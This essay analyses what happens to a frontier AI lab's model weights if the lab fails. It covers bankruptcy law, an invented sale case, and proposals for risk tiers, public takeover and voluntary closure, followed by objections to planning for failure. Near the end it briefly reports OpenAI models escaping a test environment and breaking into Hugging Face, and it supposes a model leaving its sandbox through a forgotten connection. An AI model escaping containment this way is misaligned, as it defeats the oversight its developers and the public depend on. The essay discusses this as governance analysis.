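Filing for bankruptcy triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing, seizing collateral or otherwise collecting old debts. A lender with a claim on the weights can't simply take a copy, and a cloud company can't cut off the servers over unpaid bills from before the filing, although it can insist on payment for new service. The stay lets the company keep its access controls running for a time, if it can afford to.

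Governments can continue to enforce laws that protect public health and safety after a company files for bankruptcy. A state can obtain and enforce an order to stop a dangerous practice. It can also ask a court to set a fine, but must wait with the other creditors to collect it. These rules are settled, though nobody has tried them on model weights.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer's published safety policy to cover how it secures unreleased weights. The penalty for breaking the policy is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which would do little to deter a company that already can't pay its debts. Managers still have a general duty to obey state law while they operate the business.

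A voluntary commitment is weaker still. If a developer promises on its website to let outsiders test every model, no agency has a public-safety law to enforce, and the company can stop allowing the tests. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware should hold up better in bankruptcy because those officials could try to enforce them. It is unclear whether a bankruptcy judge would treat the promises as safety regulation or as an ordinary agreement.

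### Which contracts survive

A bankrupt company can keep contracts that help it and reject those that don't. Rejection counts as a breach, but the other side's claim for damages is treated as an unsecured debt, which may pay a few cents on the dollar. A developer could therefore escape computing contracts that it could not have cancelled outside bankruptcy. It could reject its contracts with security firms and outside testers just as easily.

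Licences are harder to handle because, outside bankruptcy, a company usually can't transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the owner's consent. As Morgan Lewis explains, courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a licence. In the federal circuits that include Delaware and California, a company can't keep a licence that the law would bar it from transferring, even if it has no plan to transfer it. In the circuit that includes Texas, a company loses the licence only if it actually intends to transfer it. Anthropic is a Delaware company based in San Francisco, so the two most obvious places for it to file both follow the stricter rule. The owner of a licensed security tool could then withdraw it during the months when the model weights were most exposed.

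### Selling the weights

Most large failures now end in a sale. The company finds an opening bidder, invites others to beat the price, and asks the judge to approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer. The buyer can take the assets free of the old company's debts. If someone appeals but doesn't get the sale paused, a higher court will rarely undo a purchase made in good faith.

Selling model weights differs from selling a factory in three ways. Bidders will want to test the model before paying, and each test risks a leak. The estate could also sell copies to several buyers, which might bring in more money but would leave more companies guarding the same dangerous file. Finally, buyers take on a legal risk that the judge can't remove. Spencer Fane warns that a sale order may protect a buyer from claims over how the failed company trained its model, but not from copyright claims over the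 buyer's own use of it.

| Who might object to a buyer | Ground | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Price, fairness, good faith | Can refuse the sale |
| Secured lenders | The price doesn't cover their debt | Can usually refuse, or bid the debt instead of cash |
| The president, advised by a committee on foreign investment | National security, if the buyer is foreign | Can block the sale |
| The Commerce Department | Export controls | Can require a licence before foreign nationals get access |
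| Antitrust agencies | Competition | Can sue to stop it |
| A privacy ombudsman | Personal data | Can report to the judge but not veto |
| Safety researchers and the public | None that the code names | Can ask the judge to listen |

The antitrust agencies would look most closely at buyers such as a careful rival lab. An American software company with poor security and no AI business might pass review without any reviewing body having clear authority to refuse it on safety grounds. The government could improvise with export controls, as it did in June 2026, but those restrict foreigners.

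A small company that only bought the weights might also fall outside California's Senate Bill 53, which applies to companies that have trained a frontier model and reserves its main duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The buyer would not inherit the old developer's voluntary commitments unless the sale contract included them.

### Midlantic and property nobody wants

A bankrupt company may abandon property that is worth little or costs too much to keep. The Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had left more than 70,000 gallons of oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in leaking containers at a New York site. The mortgages exceeded the site's value, so the trustee abandoned it, dismissed the round-the-clock guards and turned off the fire-suppression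 system. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning it up.

The Court ruled by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. It called this a narrow exception that covered "imminent and identifiable harm", not speculative future violations. Lower courts have disagreed ever since about how immediate the danger must be, and in 1988 one appeals court let a fertiliser company abandon a polluted plant partly because the estate had no money available to clean it.

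No court is known to have applied *Midlantic* to model weights. The case would rarely matter for a flagship model, because somebody will want to buy it. It is more likely to matter for files with no market value, such as old models or the research copies without safety training that Anthropic makes for testing. A security team that the estate stops paying would closely resemble the guards dismissed in *Midlantic*.

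A state would have to show that the abandonment broke a safety law, but Senate Bill 53 mostly requires developers to publish a policy and follow it. The state would also have to show an imminent hazard. Its best evidence would be the developer's own tests, if they had found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company's lawyers would reply that oil leaks by itself, whereas weights do harm only if someone steals and misuses them. That argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing if the company has just fired everyone who was protecting the weights from theft.

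Deleting model weights costs almost nothing, unlike disposing of oil. A judge could order the company to erase a worthless copy instead of guarding it. However, creditors may insist that the copy has value, and litigants may need it as evidence. The company would also need someone who knows where all the copies are, and that person may have left in the first month.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Norwell spends $2 billion a month and can no longer pay its bills. It files for bankruptcy with $2 billion in cash and $9 billion of debt secured on everything it owns, including its model weights. It cuts costs to $700 million a month by rejecting its training contracts. That includes $40 million for guarding the weights and $20 million for detecting misuse. Revenue has fallen to $300 million a month, so Norwell loses $400 million a month and will run out of cash in five months.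 Its other creditors, mostly computing suppliers, claim $50 billion.

Two companies bid for the weights. An advertising company with a small security team offers the higher price. A rival lab with much better security offers less and needs three months to get through an antitrust review.

| | Advertising company | Rival lab |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $7.5bn | $6.6bn |
| Time to close | 1 month | 3 months |
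| Norwell's cash at closing | $1.6bn | $0.8bn |
| Total for creditors | $9.1bn | $7.4bn |
| Secured lenders receive | $9.0bn | $7.4bn |
| Everyone else receives | $0.1bn | Nothing |

The lenders lose $1.6 billion if the rival lab wins, while the other creditors get at most a fifth of a cent per dollar either way. Neither bid covers the secured debt, so the lenders can normally veto the safer sale, although courts disagree about the exceptions. The lenders will probably pay for the guards, because a stolen copy could scare off both bidders, but they have much less reason to pay to detect misuse.

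A judge might still want to call the safer offer the best one. There is some precedent for weighing more than price. In 1997 a federal court in New Jersey let a bankrupt nonprofit hospital company take a lower bid because its directors had a charitable mission to consider. It is an open question whether the directors of a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders, could make the same argument.

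Almost half of the $1.7 billion gap comes from delay. If the rival lab had cleared the antitrust review beforehand and could close in a month, creditors would get $8.2 billion from it, still less than the advertising company's $9.1 billion. If instead the law required any owner of such weights to have strong security, and the advertising company cut its bid by $1 billion to pay for it, its offer would be worth $8.1 billion in total and would still beat the lab's slow bid. With both changes, the lab would win by $100 million, but both would have to be in place before Norwell ran out of money.

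## Proposals for an orderly end: resolution plans, public takeover and voluntary closure

Norwell's creditors would have picked the less careful buyer because nobody had arranged a safer one while the company still had money. Several writers propose planning for this earlier. A regulator could make large labs plan their own shutdown, Congress could take over what is left after a crash, or a frontier developer could close itself while it is still rich. These proposals differ in what triggers them, who decides, who ends up with the model weights and who pays.

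### Treating large labs like large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries adopted the Basel III standards, which require banks with riskier assets to rely more on their owners' money and less on borrowing. Banks whose failure could bring down others face the strictest rules. Regulators also made the largest banks write living wills, which are plans for closing or restructuring them in an orderly way if they fail. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a counterpart for AI.

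A government coordinator would designate a lab a Systemically Important AI Institution if the lab's failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI system. The coordinator would consider the capability of the lab's models, the computing power it controls and the number of other products that depend on it. A designated lab's safety requirements would rise with its overall footprint, regardless of which model it was working on. Major computing providers could also qualify, though a small testing firm like Irregular might not.

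The scheme starts with models that labs use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive the labs' reports and CAISI, a federal testing centre, could assess them. Neither body has the legal power to demand reports, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

To decide how strict to be with a model, the coordinator would estimate its Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), a rough measure of the damage it could do if it pursued aims its developers did not intend:

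ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of computing operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system the industry has built. R is its reach, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

Mehta gives the example of an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a designated lab. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations. It can use many tools and work on long tasks but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is about 0.70. Few people use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the lab's production systems, so its reach is about 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier.

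Model X still falls in the strictest tier. The lab has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, so the assessors are unsure of their scores. The coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, which gives about 6.4 × 10^25. This rule is meant to discourage secrecy. The last two rows below extend Mehta's figures to show what the lab would gain by resolving one uncertainty at a time.

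| What the assessors know | Autonomy | Reach | ECAR | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 | No |
| Ranges left open | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Autonomy confirmed, reach still open | 0.70 | 0.25 | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reach confirmed, autonomy still open | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |

Mehta blames the result on partial disclosure of the tools, but full disclosure would not be enough to change it. The lab would do better to show how far the model's output spreads.

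Two other measures can tighten the rules further. One counts hours of adversarial testing, with less weight for testers who depend on the lab or have limited access. Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing, but these count as 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The lab's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to reach the minimum, while fully independent testers with full access would need 412. The other measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The lab would have to isolate the model from outside networks, stop it writing to the pipeline, freeze its user base and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

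The formula scores autonomy and reach against the current frontier, which is a weakness. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve and even its cautious ECAR would drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, although Model X had not changed. Mehta thinks the moving benchmark is appropriate because the rules then change with the industry.

ECAR also suits a working lab better than a failing one. An old research copy that nobody uses has almost no reach. Mehta sets a small minimum for highly capable models so that an isolated one doesn't count as harmless, but a thief who copied such a model could give it as much reach as their computing budget allowed.

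The counterpart of a bank's living will is a set of retirement and emergency shutdown plans, which Mehta describes only briefly. A lab would commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and writing the plans would reveal hidden dependencies. To retire Model X at noon, for instance, the lab would need to know which products would stop working without its pipeline. These plans are useful, but they cover the end of a model, while a living will covers the end of the bank itself. Mehta doesn't say who would guard the weights if the lab closed.

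### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta acknowledges differences between banks and AI developers. A bank's books have to balance, which gives auditors something to check, but there is no comparable check on claims about what a model can do. Credit booms build over years, whereas AI capability can change within weeks, so supervisors would have less time to think.

Banks also have counterparties who continually reprice the risk of dealing with them, and Mehta finds no equivalent for AI labs. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, but investors might well push the price up on news of a capability that made the company more dangerous.

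AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to banks until a panic passes, but nobody has an equivalent remedy if a misaligned model spreads. Mehta therefore puts more weight on precautions taken beforehand, and accepts that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta proposes treating the measures as rough instruments and testing them in exercises before relying on them.

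The coordinator could also become a threat to labs. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports to spy on labs' capabilities, demand secret access to models, or punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. Anthropic's recent experience makes such abuse easy to imagine. Mehta would keep model weights and user data out of the reports, penalise officials who used the information for other purposes, let courts review designations, and make the coordinator's powers lapse unless legislators renewed them. A hostile government could repeal some of these protections, but it would have to do so openly.

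### A public cloud after a crash

The lack of a lender matters most in a safety failure. A government could still rescue a lab that had only run out of money, though *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) argues that it shouldn't.

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research group, wants Congress to debate its response before a crash, because lawmakers rushed the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The crash could be confined to technology, like the collapse of internet companies in 2000, or it could spread through debt to the whole economy. Ramzanali argues that in either case Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or their financiers. If the government does give any of them relief, the public should get something of comparable value, such as shares.

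Congress would then buy assets that the crash had made cheap. Many of the sellers would be neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, and the separate companies that borrow money to build data centres for large tenants. The best-known neocloud, CoreWeave, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Bankruptcy courts might auction such companies' buildings, chips and power plants. Federal laboratories and state computing centres could buy them, taking care not to bid up the price, and run them as a public cloud. They could do this, for example, through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that already gives researchers computing time.

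Ramzanali also proposes that the government keep paying for AI research in fields such as medicine, energy and weather forecasting. Companies fund much of this research now, but they could quickly cut any that is unlikely to be profitable soon.

The crash looks a little less likely than it did in March. Ramzanali cited a forecast that Anthropic would not make a profit before 2029, but the company made an operating profit in the next quarter, though it lost money in the one after. The bigger limitation for an orderly end is that a public cloud would take over the chips and buildings but not the lab's weights, which would still go through bankruptcy, as Norwell's did. A public cloud could help by running a failed lab's models for a few months while customers switched, but somebody would also have to pay the security team.

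### Nationalising a failed lab

Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the company itself. They doubt that selling frontier models can ever be a good business, because each model costs a great deal to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models that are only slightly worse. But they think a lab could be worthless to shareholders and still have talented staff and products that many people need.

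Schneier and Sanders would split a failed lab in two. Its research and product work would become a national laboratory under Congress. Its data centres would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no special payout, and staff would earn civil service pay. The new agency would aim to make AI useful to the public and stop trying to build AGI, which would remove one reason to race. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. They want the public models to be open, but don't discuss who would guard the weights.

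Investors have not rejected Anthropic, as its share sale in November showed. Other supporters of public ownership don't want to wait for a collapse. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and would take it out of private hands for that reason. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of half of each leading lab's stock, which would give the public votes and board seats (Fortune, 2026).

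CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump said "I might" when asked whether the government might take stakes in the two companies. He pointed to the government's purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. If the government held a similar stake in an AI lab that failed, taxpayers would share the losses but have little say over who got the model weights.

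#### State power

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He said a central government AI would have "even more totalistic power" than a central bank's digital currency (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer makes a broader case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

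The danger of government ownership is real, but private ownership offers less protection than it seems to. The government took Fable off the market in one evening without owning any of Anthropic. Owning the company would also let the government decide what a model does, such as whom it monitors, and would remove a company that could refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February.

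On the other hand, a state may be better at guarding weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping determined foreign governments from stealing them may be impossible without government help. The government could help without owning the lab, for example by holding a failed lab's weights in a secure facility under a law that barred any agency from running them.

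#### Cost

Buying a healthy lab would be expensive. Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), more than seven times the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the federal research portfolio. A failed lab's shares would cost almost nothing, but its bills could be very large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. A government that took over the whole company would owe those payments. If it instead bought only the weights and some equipment out of bankruptcy, suppliers would bear most of the loss.

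Norwell's finances give a sense of the running costs. After dropping its training contracts, Norwell lost $400 million a month, or $4.8 billion a year, which Congress could afford. Keeping just one lab up with the frontier on Norwell's old budget would cost $24 billion a year before any revenue, equal to 12 per cent of the federal research portfolio.

#### Staff

Schneier and Sanders say that employees who dislike civil service pay can go elsewhere, if any private lab can still afford them. That is a fair answer if the whole industry has collapsed, but if only one lab has failed, its rivals will hire its best people within weeks and leave the government with a dangerous model and a shrinking staff. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, rejected the idea that a public AI programme could attract affordable staff through its mission. Some people would probably accept less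 money to keep such models safe, but a plan that depends on them should exempt the few dozen who know how the security works from the civil service pay scale.

### A lab that closes itself

A company could also stop before it fails. Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, calls on any one frontier developer to close and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe and doesn't want to be responsible for human extinction. Governments have heard many warnings from companies that kept building AI, and Dickens expects them to take a warning more seriously from a company that shuts down. He thinks the closure might also convince other labs that coordination is possible. He admits that one closure probably wouldn't produce good regulation, but considers it better than racing while doing some safety research on the side.

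Dickens suggests that if total closure seems wasteful, the company could instead spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. He asks those who would close later but not now what conditions would lead them to do so, and how anyone could know that they would follow through.

Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), an earlier essay that Dickens cites, treats closure as one of three ways a responsible developer's work could end. The developer, which Clymer calls Magma, might build AI systems it can trust to take over safety research from its human staff, or join a long pause that other developers also observe. If it can achieve neither, it can "self-destruct" by unilaterally giving up frontier development. Until then, Clymer wants Magma to keep pace with its rivals to preserve its influence. Closure is a last resort for Clymer,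 while Dickens wants a company to close now.

#### Would rivals fill the gap?

If a frontier AI company shut down, its customers would move to other labs. Its cloud suppliers would resell its computing capacity, quite possibly to its rivals, so closure could speed up their work. One reader of *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagines a rival's chief executive citing the closure the next day as evidence of how powerful AI has become, and inviting people to invest in his own, safer version. A reader on another forum where the piece was posted expected most people to see closure by a weaker lab as an elaborate excuse for losing money.

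This is a strong objection if the aim is to reduce the amount of AI development directly. Dickens's argument depends on what governments do after a lab closes, so the size of each effect matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that closure would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it led to binding rules, and raise it by 1 point if it didn't, because a careful lab had gone. Closure would then be worthwhile if the chance of getting rules were above 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 9 per cent. If losing the careful lab raised the risk by 5 points, the chance of getting rules would have to be above a third. People who disagree about closure could usefully say which of these figures they would change.

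Recent events offer a weak test of whether one lab's closure would influence rivals or governments. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman agreed within hours. The leading labs spoke out again on 30 November. By then Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes no matching delay at a rival, and reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. Labs have been quick to echo each other's statements, but there is no sign yet that a delay at one lab leads others to delay. Closing would be a much larger sacrifice than a six-week delay, so a government that ignored the delay might still respond to a closure. Amodei now argues that only a law could make every company comply.

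A closing company could also limit what its rivals gain by keeping its computing capacity and using it for safety research, as Dickens suggests. Anthropic's cash covers about half of what it owes for computing by the end of 2030, so without revenue it could pay those bills for a little over two years, even if it paid no salaries. After that, its suppliers would take the capacity back. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that such commitments give a company a powerful incentive to avoid any pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend.

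Some readers of Dickens's essay preferred a milder version in which the company stops training better models but keeps selling its existing ones. Anthropic's current revenue would roughly cover its computing payments for the next year, but that revenue wouldn't last if rivals kept improving. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Stopping at the current model would therefore probably close the company slowly, which would at least give customers time to leave and governments time to react.

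#### Who could decide, and who would get the weights?

Under Delaware law, dissolving a solvent company ordinarily requires board approval and a majority vote of the shares. At Anthropic, if the founders' special share counts in that vote, four of the seven founders and a majority of the directors could close the company even if every public shareholder objected. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could not close it alone. Lenders would have little influence because Anthropic has only $6.2 billion in debt, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Computing suppliers, however, would have very large claims.

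One of Dickens's readers suggested that before a lab sells shares to the public, it should give itself the option of closing. OpenAI could still do this by stating in its prospectus that the directors may stop frontier development on safety grounds, and letting investors pay less for the shares.

Readers disagreed about whether the US government would let a closing lab keep its weights. One expected the government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security and hand them to another contractor, while another put the odds at roughly even. The Pentagon's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act makes such a demand plausible. A company could erase its weights before announcing its closure, but it would lose the models its safety researchers study, and erasing them after an official demand might be a crime. Even if the government took everything, it would need people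 who could use it. A lab's researchers could slow the next model by refusing to work on it, if most of them agreed with the closure.

### What each proposal covers

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | Who gets the weights | Who pays | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta's shutdown plans | A dangerous model at a designated lab | The lab, under a government coordinator | The lab keeps them | The lab | Safety |
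| Ramzanali's public cloud | An AI crash | Congress | Whoever buys them in bankruptcy | Taxpayers buy data centres, investors bear losses | Financial |
| Schneier and Sanders' national labs | Markets reject the labs | Congress | A public agency | Taxpayers and users | Financial |
| Dickens's voluntary closure | The company decides it can't make AI safe | Its directors and main shareholders | The company, unless the state demands them | Shareholders and suppliers | Safety |

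None of these proposals addresses institutional failure, in which the people who would have to carry out the plan are the problem. They also do little to address political failure, apart from Mehta's limits on the coordinator. A public takeover could itself be a political failure if a government used a lab's financial trouble as a pretext for taking control.

### A plan for one lab

A lab can write a plan for its own end without waiting for Congress, but the plan would have to be clearer than the labs' safety frameworks have been. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that those frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. The table combines the sources' proposals with measures that follow from the failures described so far. "Inferred" marks items that no source here proposes for a lab.

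| Part of the plan | What the lab would settle beforehand | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | The event that starts the plan, for each of the four kinds of failure | Written triggers from Mengesha, conditions for closing from Dickens, a trigger for each kind inferred |
| Authority | Who decides, who replaces them, and who can act if they refuse | Gap found by Future of Life Institute, remedy inferred |
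| Shutdown | How to stop each model, and which products stop with it | Mehta |
| Weights | Where every copy is, and whether to guard, transfer or erase it | Inferred |
| Buyers | Who may have the weights, with legal reviews started early | Inferred |
| Reserve | Money to guard the weights after other funds run out | Inferred, though Anthropic once promised to be able to afford a pause |
| Staff and tools | Retention pay for security staff, and licences that survive bankruptcy | Inferred |
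| Customers | How much notice they get, and which services end last | Inferred |
| Government demands | Who checks that an order is lawful, and what officials may do with the lab's reports | Limits on officials from Mehta, legal check inferred |
| Testing | Regular exercises and an independent audit | Mehta, with the gap in audits found by Future of Life Institute |

The reserve is cheap if the lab sets it aside early. Guarding Norwell's weights and detecting misuse cost $60 million a month, so a year of both would cost $720 million. Norwell used to spend that much in eleven days, but the same sum was more than a third of the cash it had left when it filed for bankruptcy. The lab would have to put the money in an independent trust while it was still solvent, and get its lenders to agree, because a bankruptcy court can reverse some transfers that a company makes once it is insolvent.

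Timing matters as much for the financial trigger. Before it cut its costs, Norwell was losing $1.7 billion a month. If its plan had started with six months of cash left, it would have had $10.2 billion instead of $2 billion, and the careful rival lab could easily have finished its three-month antitrust review. Creditors would still have preferred the higher bid. Norwell could have addressed that with loan terms that allowed only buyers on an approved list to have the weights, though its lenders would presumably have charged more interest.

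An early trigger can also cause the failure it is supposed to manage. If word got out that a lab had begun its closing plan, many customers and some staff would leave. The lab could reduce this risk by starting with steps that a healthy company might take anyway. With twelve months of cash left, it could update its list of weights and ask regulators to review possible buyers, leaving the public steps until later.

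The trigger for responding to institutional failure should not depend on the judgement of the people who may have failed. For example, Anthropic could commit to stop training new frontier models whenever one of the Trust's board seats has been empty for 60 days. Jay Kreps's seat was empty for more than four months in 2026, and under this rule the founders would have pressed the trustees to fill it. But the trustees could halt training by leaving a seat empty on purpose, so the founders might well refuse to adopt the rule.

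## The case that stressing failure could weaken safety

Critics worry that a company with a plan for failure may become more likely to fail, or more willing to build something dangerous, even if a healthy lab could make such a plan at little expense. Hardly anyone has argued this in print about AI labs specifically. The writers who come closest mostly want to stop frontier development altogether, rather than shift effort from preparedness to prevention.

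### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

The expected harm from a failure is its probability multiplied by the loss it causes, or p × L. Suppose a plan removes a share r of that loss but also changes the probability of failure to q. The expected harm becomes q × (1 − r) × L, so the plan does net harm if

q > p ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose the chance of failure is 5 per cent and a plan would remove 30 per cent of the loss. The plan reduces the average loss only if the chance of failure stays below 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or about 7.1 per cent. If having the plan made people careless enough to raise the chance to 8 per cent, they would be worse off on average even if the plan removed the full 30 per cent.

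| Share of the loss the plan removes | Limit on the chance of failure, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |

The size of the loss cancels out, so the limit depends only on how much of the loss a plan can remove. A plan for insolvency could remove most of it, because much of the harm comes afterwards, when customers lose their service, guards leave and the weights go to the highest bidder, and a plan can deal with all three. If it removed 80 per cent of the harm, the chance of insolvency could rise from 5 per cent to almost 25 per cent before the plan did more harm than good.

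Loss of control over a superhuman system is at the other end of the table. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity has essentially already lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. If they are right, no plan can reduce the loss, so planning for failure does net harm if it makes failure even slightly more likely. Their argument doesn't apply to every escape, since people contained the OpenAI models that got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

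A single company can face both kinds of failure, which makes the critics' case stronger than it appears from the table. Suppose, with invented figures, that insolvency has a 5 per cent chance and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1 per cent chance and would do 1,000 units. A plan that removes 80 per cent of the harm from insolvency prevents 0.04 units on average. Writing the plan would cancel that benefit if it distracted the company enough to raise the chance of losing control from 1 to 1.004 per cent.

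Nobody could measure a change that small, and it could just as easily be in the opposite direction. For example, a company that lists every copy of its weights for its bankruptcy plan may find one that nobody was guarding. If recovery from a failure is impossible, planning can help only by making that failure less likely, so people who want labs to plan for it should explain how planning would do that.

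### Failing later, with a stronger system

The formula assumes that the loss would be the same whenever the failure came. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a later failure would cause a greater loss. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks a friend for chalk when she is four feet up. The friend should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and so fall further. If a serious AI failure is also certain, they argue, safety measures postpone it until AI is more powerful and can do more damage.

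The argument also extends to measures that soften a failure, because these are likely to affect when it happens. If a plan cuts the loss by 30 per cent but also delays the failure, and the delay makes it 50 per cent worse, the loss is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times the original. Another concern is that some plans make the timing less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year five causes 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year three or year seven causes 29 on average.

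This argument depends on failure being certain. If people might learn to build AI safely, delaying failure gives them time to do it. Many measures in a resolution plan would also have little effect on when failure happens. For example, a list of approved buyers for a bankrupt lab's weights doesn't obviously delay the failure of its models. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as antivirals for an expected infection, provided it doesn't speed up the development of more powerful AI. In the climbing analogy, they also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since the climber could use them to climb safely and to slow a fall.

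Their argument counts against prevention at least as much as against preparedness, so it doesn't support companies doing more prevention and less preparedness. They suggest that it might instead support banning some AI research.

### Would a fallback make developers less careful?

Moral hazard is the most familiar objection. Suppose a developer would lose $40 billion in a failure and can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that cuts the chance of failure from 8 per cent to 5 per cent. The safeguard saves it $1.2 billion on average, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the government provides a fallback that reduces everyone's losses by 30 per cent, including the developer's. The developer would then lose only $28 billion, and the safeguard would save it only $840 million on average, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. The chance of failure stays at 8 per cent, and the fallback does net harm, because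 a 30 per cent cut in losses makes up for the missing safeguard only if the chance of failure is below 7.1 per cent.

A fallback weakens the developer's incentive to prevent failure only if it protects the developer. If it protected customers and the public but left the shareholders to lose their $40 billion, the developer would still buy the safeguard. This is a reason to prefer a resolution plan that wipes out shareholders to a rescue that spares them. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* calls on the federal government to make clear that it won't tolerate a bailout of the industry. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so if an accident would bankrupt it several times over, a plan that reduces the harm to the public by a third barely changes its incentives, which were already too weak.

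Insurance raises the same problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats moral hazard as something insurers must overcome, and responds to the objection that insuring frontier AI would crowd out rules meant to prevent accidents. It favours a narrow, restrictive insurance mandate over a broad, permissive one. Engineers may also become less careful for non-financial reasons, and only behavioural studies can show how much.

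### Taking people away from prevention

Planning for an AI lab's failure could weaken safety by taking security staff away from guarding the model weights. Few people know where the weights are, how the monitoring works and which models are dangerous, and a good plan needs their help. Nobody seems to have made this objection in print, but it is easy to reconstruct.

Suppose 40 people at a lab have this knowledge, and preparing the plan takes three of them two months. That is 6 of the group's 480 working months in a year, or 1.25 per cent. This average understates the disruption if the two months fall just before a major release. Keeping the plan current would take additional time every year.

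Much of a resolution plan needs other people, though, such as lawyers to find out which software licences would survive bankruptcy and finance staff to work out how long the cash would last. Some technical work also serves both purposes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method from safety engineering in which analysts trace how decisions and controls could lead to a loss. They use the resulting scenarios to choose safeguards, but a developer could also share them with government bodies as a basis for response plans and exercises.

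For example, analysts might find that a model could leave its test environment through a forgotten internet connection. Engineers would close the connection, and the response team would practise what to do if the engineers had missed another one. The practice adds little work once staff have found and closed the first connection. The objection is stronger against a plan that a separate team writes from scratch to satisfy a regulator and then asks the security staff to correct.

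### False assurance

Much of the critics' case comes from the proponents themselves. Mengesha is concerned that companies will mistake a filed plan for readiness, and points out that a library of scenarios can be too narrow to include the crisis that happens, or so broad that nobody can prepare properly for anything in it. Mehta identifies seven ways the banking-style scheme could fail and offers a remedy for each.

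False assurance matters most when someone acts on it. A board might release a model it would otherwise have held back, or a legislator might drop a bill because the labs seem to have the problem under control. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that seemingly safe AI also attracts more money from investors, and that this money brings dangerous systems sooner.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for, and that there are gaps in putting response plans into practice. But it considers response planning necessary because it expects frontier AI to cause some incidents and wider harm even with safeguards in place. A board without a plan can have false assurance too, since its directors may assume that somebody would know what to do.

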